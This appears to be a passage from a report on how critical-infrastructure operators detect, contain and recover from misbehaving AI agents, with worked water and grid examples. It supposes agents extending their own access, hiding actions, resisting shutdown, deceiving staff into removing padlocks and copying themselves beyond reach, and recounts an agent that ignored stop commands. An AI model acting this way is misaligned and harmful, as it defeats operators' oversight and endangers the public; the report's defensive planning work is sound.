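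These levels describe the state of a technology across many users, so they are more useful for deciding how much to trust a product than for deciding what a control room should do in the moment. For example, if other customers of the same model reported a consistent pattern of agents extending their own access, an operator could withdraw its agent's write access before anything happened at its own plant. The levels are hard to apply to a single severe case. If one agent hid its actions and injured someone, that would be an isolated incident, as in level 2, but it would also involve the concealment and harm of level 4.

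### How quickly must the operator act?

Detection, decision and action together must take less time than the process takes to cause harm. The operator should estimate each of these times cautiously, for the worst shift, such as a holiday night, because the average response can be fast enough even when some responses come too late. Two hypothetical cases show how much these times can differ.

In the reservoir case, the water is 3 metres deep when the agent stops the pumps, so the reservoir holds 12,000 cubic metres. The town starts to lose pressure when only 2,000 remain, which takes ten hours at 1,000 cubic metres an hour. The comparison with the level sensor warns staff after ten minutes. They take half an hour to decide, and a crew takes 90 minutes to reach the pumps and restart them, so the pumps are running again 2 hours 10 minutes after they stopped. With only the low-level alarm, this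 would take four hours, which is still soon enough. But if the control-room screen shows only the agent's reports, the first warning may be a customer's call after ten hours, too late for the crew to prevent the loss of pressure.

A grid can fail in seconds. Suppose an island uses 1,000 megawatts at a frequency of 50 hertz. An agent controls large batteries that are supplying 50 megawatts, and it suddenly orders them to charge at 50 megawatts. The grid is now 100 megawatts short. The heavy spinning parts of the generators make up the difference from their own energy of motion, and they slow down as a result, which lowers the frequency. At first,

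fall in frequency per second = 50 × shortage ÷ (2 × energy of motion).

If a 50-hertz grid is short of 100 megawatts and its spinning parts store 4,000 megawatt-seconds, the frequency falls by 50 × 100 ÷ 8,000 = 0.625 hertz each second. Unless other power stations respond first, emergency equipment set to start disconnecting customers at 49 hertz will do so after 1.6 seconds, which is too soon for anyone to read an alarm and act on it.

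The protection must therefore be automatic and close to the batteries. A simple relay could measure the frequency and override the agent below 49.8 hertz, which the grid reaches after about 0.3 seconds. If the batteries took another 0.2 seconds to resume supplying 50 megawatts, the frequency would stop falling at about 49.7 hertz, and no customer would lose power.

An operator can also slow the process down. If the battery controller let the agent change the output by only 5 megawatts a minute, the same bad order would take 20 minutes to have its full effect, giving power stations time to adjust and staff time to step in. The relay would need an exemption because it has to act quickly.

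The deadline for containment also depends on how fast the agent can move through the operator's systems. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites one security company's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. These attackers were people, but an AI agent with similar skills might move at least as fast. The town in the example has ten hours of water, but an agent could reach a second pumping station or change the passwords the crew needs within the first hour.

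The FBI advises organisations to decide beforehand which protections should work automatically, and suggests revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems as candidates. Applied to the two cases, that gives the following division:

| Step | Grid: 1.6 seconds | Reservoir: 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Automatic, at the battery | Automatic alarm |
| Decide what to do | Automatic, by a fixed rule | Person on shift |
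| Correct the process | Automatic, by the relay | Person on shift or repair crew |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Automatic when the relay operates | Automatic if the agent tries to reach other systems, otherwise the person on shift |
| Isolate network zones | Staff, once the grid is stable | Staff |
| Copy the logs | Automatic and continuous | Automatic and continuous |

### In what order should staff cut off the agent?

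Making the plant safe comes first, because cutting off the agent will not restart a pump that it has stopped. If two people are on shift, one can deal with the pump and the other with the agent. A sensible order for containing the agent, inferred from the official advice and the needs of a plant, starts with the steps that are quickest and disturb the service least:

1. Revoke credentials. Staff cancel the agent's passwords and keys, and end any session that is already open. An account that stays signed in may go on working after its password has changed.
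2. Cut write access. Staff set the controllers to ignore commands from the agent, ideally with a switch on the equipment itself. This also stops an agent that has stolen somebody else's password, if the switch blocks all remote commands.
3. Isolate network zones. Staff close the connections between the affected zone and the rest of the plant. This can stop an agent from spreading, but may also cut off forecasts, alarms or remote support.
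4. Stop the agent. Staff pause the program and every copy of it, or ask the vendor to do so.
5. Preserve evidence. Staff save the computer's memory and disks, the agent's instructions, everything it read, and the settings of the controllers.

Stopping the agent is only the fourth step for two reasons. First, the command to stop may not work, while the first three steps work from outside the agent and don't depend on it following commands. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, recounts how Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, tried many times to stop an agent that was deleting emails and finally had to run to the computer and shut it down there. Second, ending a program erases what it held in memory. If the computer allows it, staff should pause the agent, copy the memory, and only then shut it down. They should not delay the first two steps to collect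 evidence.

Operators need to protect the log long before an incident. CISA recommends sending logs to a separate platform that security staff monitor and protect from tampering. It also recommends practising the collection of disk images and memory.

The procedure is different when the agent comes from outside, because the operator cannot stop a program on someone else's computer. The operator can still revoke the accounts that the agent has stolen, block remote commands and isolate the zones, but it needs help from whoever runs the agent to carry out step four. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether their plans cover a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers.

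#### Who may act without asking?

CISA advises organisations to name in advance the people who may carry out containment actions that managers have already approved and staff have tested. A named person on shift can then cut the agent's access without waiting for a manager's approval.

Approval should cover specific actions. Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends a decision tree that sets out what staff can isolate without breaking the service and what doing nothing would cost. For the waterworks, part of it might look like this:

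| Action | Who may take it alone | What the service loses | When to ask a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Anyone on shift | Automatic scheduling | Never |
| Switch controllers to ignore remote commands | Anyone on shift | Remote control of the pumps | If no crew is available |
| Isolate the control room from the office network | Shift leader | Forecasts and the vendor's support | During a storm |
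| Isolate all pumping stations | Duty manager | All remote monitoring | Always |

Staff should test each containment action on a quiet day, with a crew standing by, because a written procedure may depend on a switch that someone has since removed or an account that only the agent now uses.

#### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* helps operators choose between automatic and human action. It distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as several AI systems reacting to each other too quickly, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it.

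For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which operate automatically and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges already halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed a safety limit. For an adversarial system, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation, in which people authorise each stronger step and keep it in force until they have checked that the threat is gone.

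The framework also sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 covers local measures, up to shutting down a single facility. Class 1 restricts computing, networks or robots more widely, and class 2 shuts down power and production on a large scale. Nearly all of an operator's own measures belong in class 0, although a government might order the operator to take part in the other two. The framework is meant for catastrophes, so applying it to one waterworks goes beyond its purpose. But its suggestions for a single facility are modest and practical, and include automatic kill switches, limits on how fast an AI system may make decisions, and points at which a person must approve the next step.

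A shift worker cannot know in the first minutes whether an agent has made a mistake or is resisting control. A quick restart would be appropriate after a mistake, but it would help an agent that is resisting control. A breaker that trips automatically and that only a person can reset is safer.

Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit breaker should fail safe, so that disconnection follows if the breaker itself stops working. In a plant, the breaker must disconnect the AI system, not the customers. For example, an independent monitor could send the pump controller a signal every ten seconds. If the signal stopped for any reason, the controller would ignore the agent and return to its own fixed rules.

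### False alarms and unfinished tasks

Disconnecting an agent too readily also does harm. Suppose an agent sends 500 commands a day, and one command in 100 days is harmful. Suppose also that a monitor flags 99 per cent of harmful commands and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. Over 100 days, the monitor would raise about 250 false alarms and one real alarm. If every alarm disconnected the agent, the plant would lose the agent two or three times a day, and staff would soon find a way to bypass the monitor.

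If a second, independent check confirms one false alarm in 100 and nine real alarms in ten, false alarms fall to two or three in 100 days. However, the two checks together miss about 11 per cent of harmful commands, compared with 1 per cent for the first check alone.

The operator can then decide how strongly to respond. A containment step is worth taking if

chance that the alarm is real > cost of the step ÷ harm that the step would prevent.

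Suppose a harmful command causes $100,000 of damage, cutting the agent's write access costs $500 in staff time, and isolating the control room costs $50,000. Cutting write access is worthwhile if the chance that the command is harmful is above 0.5 per cent. If only one check flags the command, that chance is about 0.4 per cent, so the system should only hold the command and ask a person. If both checks flag it, the chance is about 26 per cent, and the system should cut write access at once. Isolating the control room is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50 per cent, so staff should wait for further evidence, such as a connection to an unknown address, before doing that.

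These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough. The method also gives too little weight to harm that money cannot repair and to the possibility that an agent uses the waiting time to spread. But it shows why the early, less disruptive steps should need much less evidence than the later ones. At a hospital, even the first step may carry a high risk, because disconnecting an AI system might itself endanger patients.

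Cutting off an agent halfway through a task creates a separate danger. Suppose an agent is emptying a water main for repairs. It has closed the supply and opened the drain, and would normally close the drain before refilling the pipe. If staff cut its access before then, the drain stays open, and a worker who reopens the supply by hand may flood the street. The control room therefore needs a list of unfinished operations, compiled from the controllers' records, not the agent's. For each operation, engineers should decide in advance whether the controller will complete it, reverse it or hold it until a person arrives. If none of these is safe, the agent should not perform the task.

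### Would this stop a far more capable system?

A much more capable AI system might predict every alarm, keep its commands within the limits until it was ready, and copy itself beyond the operator's reach. It might also persuade staff that an alarm was false. If so, the checks described above would catch only careless or fairly weak agents.

Gruetzemacher replies that defenders can rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence removes, so they do not need to outsmart such a system. The examples include hand-operated shutdown switches for energy infrastructure and hardware that accepts a command only with a valid cryptographic key. This approach builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, who want to close the easy routes so that a superintelligent system has only routes, such as persuading people, where it has a significant chance of failing or being noticed.

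The reply is strongest for physical measures. An agent cannot send a command through an unplugged cable, or close a breaker that an engineer has opened and locked by hand. Cryptography offers less certainty because it depends on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard, and a stolen key defeats it even if those assumptions hold.

The easiest way for an AI agent to get around physical safeguards is still to trick people into helping. An agent that cannot remove a padlock may send a technician a convincing message that appears to come from the chief engineer, asking them to remove it. The operator can require two people to confirm such a request face to face and to inspect the equipment instead of relying on what a screen shows. These checks make deception harder but do not rule it out.

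The reply also helps less with detection than with containment. If a system gives no warning, staff won't know when to shut it down. Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside the framework, but argues that the response should still work when detection is poor. This gives operators a reason to favour protections that need no alarm, such as credentials that expire every night, one-way data links, and regular periods when staff disconnect the agent.

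These measures would make one plant harder to use against its own customers if the operator had installed them beforehand, but none would defeat a highly capable system loose in the wider world. Gruetzemacher offers no plan for responding to cases in which people could never regain control, only preparation to prevent them.

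## How can a service run without its AI, and when may the AI return?

Cutting off an AI system protects people only if the service can carry on without it. The waterworks with the chlorine agent has two fallbacks. The dosing controller can set the dose by its fixed rule, which needs no extra staff but probably wastes some chlorine. If staff no longer trust the controller either, they have to dose the water by hand, day and night. An operator should plan for both, because staff can't rely on the controllers if an intruder has reached them.

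People cannot do some jobs manually, so the fallback has to be simple automation, such as the relay at the batteries on the island grid.

### How long could the waterworks last?

A plan for running without AI starts with the minimum service the operator must deliver. *CI Fortify* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance written with help from CISA and other agencies, tells operators to identify their critical customers and set a delivery target based on those customers' needs, such as gallons of water a day.

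Suppose the waterworks supplies 100 litres a second on an average day. Its managers find that 60 would be enough for the hospital, homes and fire hydrants if two factories closed and nobody watered their gardens. They should agree on the closures with the factories beforehand. At 60 litres a second, the works would treat about 5,200 cubic metres of water a day, which would take 5.2 kilograms of chlorine at 1 milligram per litre.

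Dosing by hand also takes two extra people at all times, one at the chlorine pump and one at the filters, which adds up to 336 hours of work a week. Four people at the works know how to dose by hand.

| Resource | In hand | Use in fallback | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 150 kg | 5.2 kg a day | 29 days |
| Trained staff | 4 people | 84 hours a week each | About a week |
| Generator fuel, if the power also fails | 6,000 litres | 2,000 litres a day | 3 days |

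Fallback operation ends when the scarcest resource runs out. With mains power, this works can run for about a week, and buying more chlorine would not extend that because the limit is trained staff. Training five more people would cut each person's hours to about 37 a week, though covering holidays and sickness would take one or two more. The extra staff could come from the office, a neighbouring utility or the list of recent retirees.

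The trained staff need equipment that works without the network. The pump needs a switch on its casing that blocks remote commands, and a flow gauge that staff can read on the spot. A printed card should give the pump setting for each flow and each level of cloudiness, so that staff don't have to calculate it. A hand-held kit replaces the online chlorine analyser. The works also needs a spare controller loaded with a tested program, and radios that don't depend on the public telephone network.

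An operator should rely only on supplies and help it has a firm claim to. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that in a crisis operators will compete for vendors, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. In July 2026 a coordinated cyberattack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota within two days (Vicens, *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'*, 2026). Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems (Associated Press, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026). Michigan's systems kept operating safely, and Minnesota's IT agency knew of no city asking residents to change their water use. But if all these utilities had needed the same few engineers to rebuild their controllers, most would have had to wait.

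### What CI Fortify asks for

CISA launched its own CI Fortify programme in May 2026, and it is the closest thing to an official standard for fallback operation. CISA asks operators to plan for a crisis in which the internet, telecommunications, vendors and upstream suppliers are unreliable and attackers already have access to the OT network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

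The programme's two aims are isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting OT from business and outside networks before an attack can spread, while still supplying critical customers. CISA wants operators to be able to work safely in that state "for weeks to months" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). Recovery means preparing for isolation to fail by documenting systems, backing up important files, and practising how to replace equipment and switch to manual operation. CISA (2026) added the detailed isolation guidance on 28 July and called physical isolation the most "risk-effective" solution.

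The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a firmer target. It encourages operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely. The invented waterworks' one week falls far short of this. None of this guidance is binding in itself, and the 2026 guidance says that its "must" statements are best practice, not law.

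Isolation creates work because people must take over any automatic process that crosses the boundary, such as sending laboratory results to the control room. Isolation also exposes unnoticed dependencies. The plant may get its clock time or staff logins from the office network, and the law firm Crowell points out that some recovery procedures need a licensing server, a computer elsewhere that confirms the customer has paid for the software.

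Both agencies wrote with attacks by states in mind. Australia's accompanying notice, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, mentions advanced AI only as a tool that makes attackers more capable. Applying the advice to an operator's own AI is therefore an inference, and the result depends on where the model runs. An agent rented over the internet becomes unavailable when the plant disconnects, so an operator that can meet CISA's aim can also run without that agent. A model on a server inside the OT network keeps running. Isolation would then leave a misbehaving agent connected to the pumps while cutting off the vendor who might help stop it. The isolation plan therefore needs a separate step for switching off local AI.

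### Services that have run without their computers

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Normal operations took far longer to restore because the attackers had also disabled equipment that carried remote commands. Two months later, a US government alert described the companies as still running under constraints.

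Ukraine's crews succeeded because the substations still had hand controls and people who knew how to use them, so the case provides little evidence about a grid whose owner has removed either. The crews also didn't have to take over decisions from an AI system. They knew which breakers should be closed, whereas staff replacing an AI scheduler would first have to work out the schedule.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, lost much of its IT to ransomware on 19 March 2019. Its plants switched to manual operation, and retired workers came back to help at some of them. A week later, the division that shapes aluminium into finished profiles was producing at 70 to 80 per cent of its usual rate, apart from one unit that had almost stopped. The company refused to pay the ransom, and the attack cost it roughly $70 million. This is good evidence that a large company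 can run for weeks using paper and workers' memory. But a waterworks cannot deliver late as a metal manufacturer can. The retired workers also remembered how the plants ran before the software, and fewer people will have that experience each year.

In October 2020 a cyberattack forced the University of Vermont's hospital network to work on paper. Its main hospital had no electronic patient records for about four weeks, and the attack cost more than $50 million. Some of the younger doctors had never written an order on paper. The telephones also failed, so staff bought walkie-talkies. The paper fallback kept the hospital open but did not keep every patient safe, because staff could not see some chemotherapy patients' treatment plans and had to turn them away. An AI system that checks prescriptions would have gone down along with the records, and the effects of losing it would have been hard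 to separate from those of the other failures.

In 2021, by contrast, attackers broke into the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Fuel shortages lasted a week, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. An operator that cannot run without its office computers may have to shut down its own service when those computers are compromised.

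People carried out all four attacks, and the physical process was no harder to understand afterwards. None of these cases shows what happens when an AI has run a plant for years in ways its staff never learned.

### Do staff keep the skills?

The best evidence comes from outside infrastructure. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning had mostly survived, even with little practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

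Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres before and after they began to use an AI tool that marks suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they had the tool, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the fall. If using the tool did weaken the doctors' skills, it did so within months.

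Neither study involved a control room, but together they suggest that a waterworks should worry more about whether staff can identify the right valve than whether they can operate it.

Skills also disappear when nobody new learns them. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many US government systems still use but introductory courses rarely teach. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments going. Price worries that expectations alone could cause similar shortages in other trades, since few people will spend years learning a job that they expect AI to take over.

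### Dependence that is expensive to undo

In a December 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, Pendleton and colleagues extend this worry from skills to whole systems. They compare AI with the internet. Utilities gradually connected their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes, because a failed model at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility may cut off the water supply.

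Its central recommendation is that federal and state governments and businesses should now apply established methods for making new technology resilient, before changing course becomes too expensive. Pendleton and colleagues answer the usual objection, that such measures would slow adoption, by arguing that the current momentum behind AI is strong enough to withstand them.

The argument is based on a year of research and a comparison with the internet, not on a measured cost of reversal. The comparison is persuasive because few utilities could now disconnect from the internet for long. But it also shows that dependence can be worthwhile, since few would want to go back to operating as they did in the 1980s.

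A single operator can best use the warning by applying it to particular decisions. If the waterworks stops practising hand dosing, it can start again next month, but if it lets its experienced staff retire, it needs years to train others. If it builds a smaller storage tank because the agent forecasts well, it can recover the lost hours of reserve only by building more storage. Each time managers give an AI more to do, they could therefore write down what it would take to go back. They could also refuse to treat the AI's good performance as a reason to remove hand controls or physical reserves.

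Using AI for cyber defence adds to the same dependence. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, recommends making operational resilience a central aim of American AI policy. One of its three groups of recommendations would help operators use AI-enabled cyber defences in OT. That may well be wise, but each tool is another system the plant has to be able to run without.

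### Rebuilding the plant before reconnecting it

While the service runs in fallback, engineers have to find out what they can still trust. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping tested, known-good offline backups of firmware, settings and procedures. It gives several reasons to rebuild completely, including that an attacker may have planted something that triggers after isolation, and that the ordinary backups may no longer be trustworthy.

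When an operator restores a system that an AI agent controlled, the backup's date matters as much as its safety. If the agent began shifting alarm limits six weeks before anyone noticed, every weekly backup made since then contains the altered limits, and restoring one would bring them back. The operator therefore has to keep several months of backups and choose one made before the earliest suspect command.

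Engineers should then compare the program in each controller with the stored copy, using a laptop that the agent could never reach. Somebody also has to check every set point, alarm limit and timer against the engineering documents, because a controller can run the right program with the wrong set point. At the waterworks, these checks include the dose limit tied to the flow, the 30-minute timer for temporary doses, and the chlorine levels at which the safety system closes the outlet valve.

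Operators issue new credentials after the affected computers are clean, because an agent or intruder still on one of them could read the new passwords. The credentials they replace should include all those the agent was able to read, including those for vendors' accounts and the keys machines use with one another.

Reconnecting an isolated system is risky. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that isolated systems miss security updates, and that staff will carry data in on USB sticks while the machines that scan those sticks for malicious code may also be out of date. Operators should update and scan systems before reopening a connection, and reopen connections one at a time so they can tell which one causes a problem.

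Operators can look for the cause while this work continues. If a meter was faulty, it needs replacing, and if a password was stolen, passwords need better protection. If the agent acted without instruction, it could do so again even in a clean plant.

### From observing to advising to acting

No standard sets out how to return an AI to service at a plant after an incident. The stages below are inferred from the official advice to increase an agent's autonomy gradually, and the periods are illustrative. Each job title refers to one named person, who has a named deputy.

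| Stage | What the agent may do | What the operator needs first | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Read copied data and record the doses it would have set | A rebuilt plant, new credentials and a written finding on the cause | Control engineer |
| Advising | Suggest doses to the person on shift | 30 days without a dangerous dose on record, including some with cloudy water | Operations manager |
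| Acting | Set the dose within the controller's limits, at first only by day | 60 days of advice that staff have checked against independent readings, and a successful day without the agent | Senior manager outside the project |

If no dangerous dose appears in 30 days of observation, the true rate could still be as high as three a month, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The observing stage can therefore reveal that an agent is unsafe, but passing it does not show that an agent is safe.

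The plant must also be back to normal before the AI returns. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI in infrastructure copes poorly with crises that go beyond its training assumptions, and that operators should limit its autonomy. Tired staff will most want the agent back while the works is still disrupted, for example with one filter out of service and two factories closed, but the agent has never encountered those conditions.

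If the agent ever tries to exceed its limits, the operator should return it to observing without waiting for a meeting. If investigators never find the cause, the agent should do no more than advise. Some agents should not return. The operator can judge the agent's value by comparing chlorine use, hours worked and water quality during the weeks without it with the same weeks of the year before. If the difference is small, the operator can keep using the fixed rule.

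### Practising before it is needed

Crowell reads CISA's advice as a call for tabletop exercises and drills as well as written plans. Geller (2026) reported in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that a trade group for infrastructure operators gave chief executives similar advice in November 2026.

A tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario, takes an afternoon and is good at revealing unclear responsibilities, such as two people each thinking the other will call the hospital. To find out whether the hand switch on a pump has rusted, a crew has to go to the pump and use the switch, which they can do in an hour with a second pump standing by.

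The fullest test is a planned day without the AI. At the waterworks, engineers would choose a day with moderate demand and set the controller to ignore the agent, which would keep recording the doses it would have set. The fixed rule would set the dose for the first few hours. The crew would then take over by hand, with the safety system still active and an engineer ready to restore the fixed rule if the chlorine level leaves a narrow band well inside the safe range. The crew should choose the doses and explain their choices, because the pilots struggled with judgement rather than manual control. One gauge could also be set to show a false reading, to test who notices.

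Useful measurements include:

- the minutes between the order and the first correct dose set by hand
- the share of water samples within the safe range
- every error in the printed procedures
- every login, file or telephone call that the crew turned out to need from outside
- the number of people the work took, compared with the plan

The plan should use the slowest crew's time. With six crews and one such day a month, each crew practises twice a year. Crews will do better when they know the date, so a few short drills should be unannounced.

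The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together, because a test of one system can miss the dependencies between them. This is sound advice for a mature programme, but it is risky as a first test. An operator that has never run without its AI should start with a single component, such as one pump.

### Is manual capacity worth its cost?

Spare staff and manual controls look like waste in years when nothing goes wrong. As an invented example, suppose the extra training, drills and upkeep of manual controls cost the waterworks $200,000 a year, and a week without safe water would cost the town $20 million. If the fallback were certain to prevent that loss, it would pay for itself once the chance of needing it exceeded 1 per cent a year. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would be 2 per cent. The chance of needing the fallback covers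 every cause, including ransomware, floods and a supplier's bankruptcy.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made the best-known case for letting a human skill go when he said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Price observes that the advice still looks premature a decade later. The US Naval Academy had similarly stopped teaching navigation by the stars by 2006, but it resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an attack could disable satellite navigation. The Navy could reverse its decision easily because books and sextants had survived, whereas a utility that has scrapped its control panel would find it harder to go back.

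A better objection is that manual operation is dangerous. People who dose chlorine by hand twice a year will make mistakes that a controller would not, and each drill exposes the town to a little of that risk. The same $200,000 might buy a second controller of a different make, with its own sensors and no connection to anything else. This objection is decisive for fast processes. For slow ones like water treatment, the second controller should probably be the first backup, with enough capacity for manual operation to cover the days it might take to repair both controllers.

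Jackson goes further and treats resilience as a competitive advantage. In the RAND paper's scenarios, even modest advantages in resilience compound over time as AI accidents become normal. The scenarios explore what could happen, so they will not persuade a finance director who has to cut this year's budget. That director may be more impressed by Norsk Hydro, where former employees who had left years before helped keep the plants running.

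## How do the procedures differ between electricity, water, hospitals and finance?

An operator's sector largely determines how fast an error causes harm, what staff can do by hand and which regulator they answer to. The rules described here are mainly American, with European ones added for finance. The procedures at the end of each part are inferences unless attributed to a regulator.

### Electricity

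Power companies use AI mainly to look after equipment. An April 2026 survey of executives at 60 American utilities, reported in T&D World's *Deloitte*, found that the most mature uses were inspecting assets, monitoring their condition, detecting faults early and managing outages. The industry's research institute, EPRI, offers an assistant that answers plain-English questions about control-room alarms (EPRI, 2026).

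The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, uses language models to check requests to shut down lines and power stations for maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan presented the pilot as purely advisory in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. A group of agents now does this work every night, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account by the AI system's vendor. Staff who coordinate the grid across much of the western United States receive about 700 new requests a day and spend about 40 hours reviewing them. The agents analyse more than 500 in under eight minutes.

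Staff still make the final decision. The danger is that the agents miss a conflict, such as two repairs that would together leave a city with a single line. Khuhro reports the time saved but not how often the agents miss conflicts. When a conference panel on the system was asked about missed events, part of the answer was that people provide a second line of defence. That defence will be weak if staff get used to reading only the requests that the agents flag.

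AI is also moving closer to power equipment. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that some companies are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Attackers struck this kind of distributed equipment in Poland in December 2025. Dragos sells the monitoring that the article recommends, but the article's advice to record every dependence on AI and stay able to work without it is sound for any power company.

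On a power grid, a bad maintenance plan may take days to cause trouble, but a bad command to a large battery can black out customers in seconds, as on the island grid. The safeguards that need no software are the spinning mass of the generators and the breakers that crews can open and lock by hand. Most modern protective relays are small computers, so they are independent of the AI agent only if it cannot access their settings.

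Grid companies also keep operating reserves, which are power stations and batteries that can quickly replace a lost supply. As a last resort, they can use islanding, in which part of the grid separates and runs on its own power stations. An island can keep a city supplied while the rest of the grid is in trouble, but it has less spinning mass, so the same error changes its frequency faster.

The reliability body NERC writes binding rules for the high-voltage grid, and the federal energy regulator FERC approves them. The cybersecurity rules, called the CIP standards, control who and what can reach important grid computers. A newer version of one standard, CIP-003-9, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), and adds controls on vendors' remote access to lower-risk sites. In March, FERC (2026) approved 11 updated CIP standards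 that make it easier to use virtual machines. Energy Central notes that the CIP standards neither allow nor forbid AI, because nearly all of them date from before generative AI became important. A power company must still meet the access rules when its software contains an AI model. It can't pass that duty to the vendor, because sector rules typically bind owners and operators rather than equipment suppliers, as *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* points out.

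#### When 1,500 megawatts of data centres left the grid

Losing control of AI adds a risk for electricity operators that no other sector has to the same degree, because the computers that run AI are among the largest loads on the grid.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America. Automatic equipment at both ends tried to put the line back into service, as designed. This caused six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second and making nearby voltage dip sharply. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres, although the utilities had not disconnected any of them.

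Data centres use batteries to get through such dips and start generators if the power stays off. Some also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 per cent above its nominal value, and control-room staff had to switch off equipment that was raising it.

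Neither rise was dangerous. NERC was worried because grid companies had always planned for losing large power stations, which makes frequency fall, but had not expected to lose so much demand at once. The review also warned that a large load can cause trouble if it returns too fast.

A bigger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, reported that a failed line in Northern Virginia led data centres to cut their demand by 2,970 megawatts. The voltage rose as a result, which caused a second group to drop another 1,099 megawatts. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, almost 4 per cent of PJM's demand at the time. Staff brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the standards allow.

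#### Why shutting down AI is a grid event

The emergency shutdowns that researchers have proposed for containing an AI system would cause the same sudden loss of demand as these two events. If frequency rose in the same proportion to lost demand as in July 2024, losing 10,000 megawatts at once would raise it by about 0.3 hertz. Voltage problems would probably occur sooner, because data centres cluster in a few places. A government that ordered the shutdown without telling the grid companies could therefore black out the hospitals and waterworks it was trying to protect.

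Cutting the power from outside might not stop the AI. In July 2024 the data centres disconnected from the grid so that their computers could keep running. If a grid company cut the power to a data centre, the batteries and generators would take over and the model could run until the fuel ran out, so someone inside has to stop it.

Stopping only the software also affects the grid, since computers that suddenly have no work draw less power. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC already sees a "high impact" risk in the extreme power swings that AI training causes. A gradual shutdown would be easier on the grid, but cutting 3,000 megawatts at 100 megawatts a minute would take half an hour, and part of the AI would keep running throughout. A data centre could perhaps stop the AI at once and divert the power to batteries or large heaters while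 the grid adjusts, but it would have to install and test that equipment beforehand.

Electricity regulators are starting to write rules for data centres as customers, but not for shutdowns of this kind. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued in May, required grid companies to acknowledge seven recommended actions and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for not carrying them out. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on 16 July, requires NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year. The drafts listed in NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) cover connection studies, operating data and communications, and the coordination of protective equipment.

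The standards, as written in October, would apply to data centres and similar sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards will not require data centres to stay connected through brief dips. PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

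Four procedures follow for a grid company:

- Study the sudden loss of the largest cluster of data centres, and its return. NERC recommends studying such losses, including those that customers initiate. A deliberate AI shutdown would be one more case.
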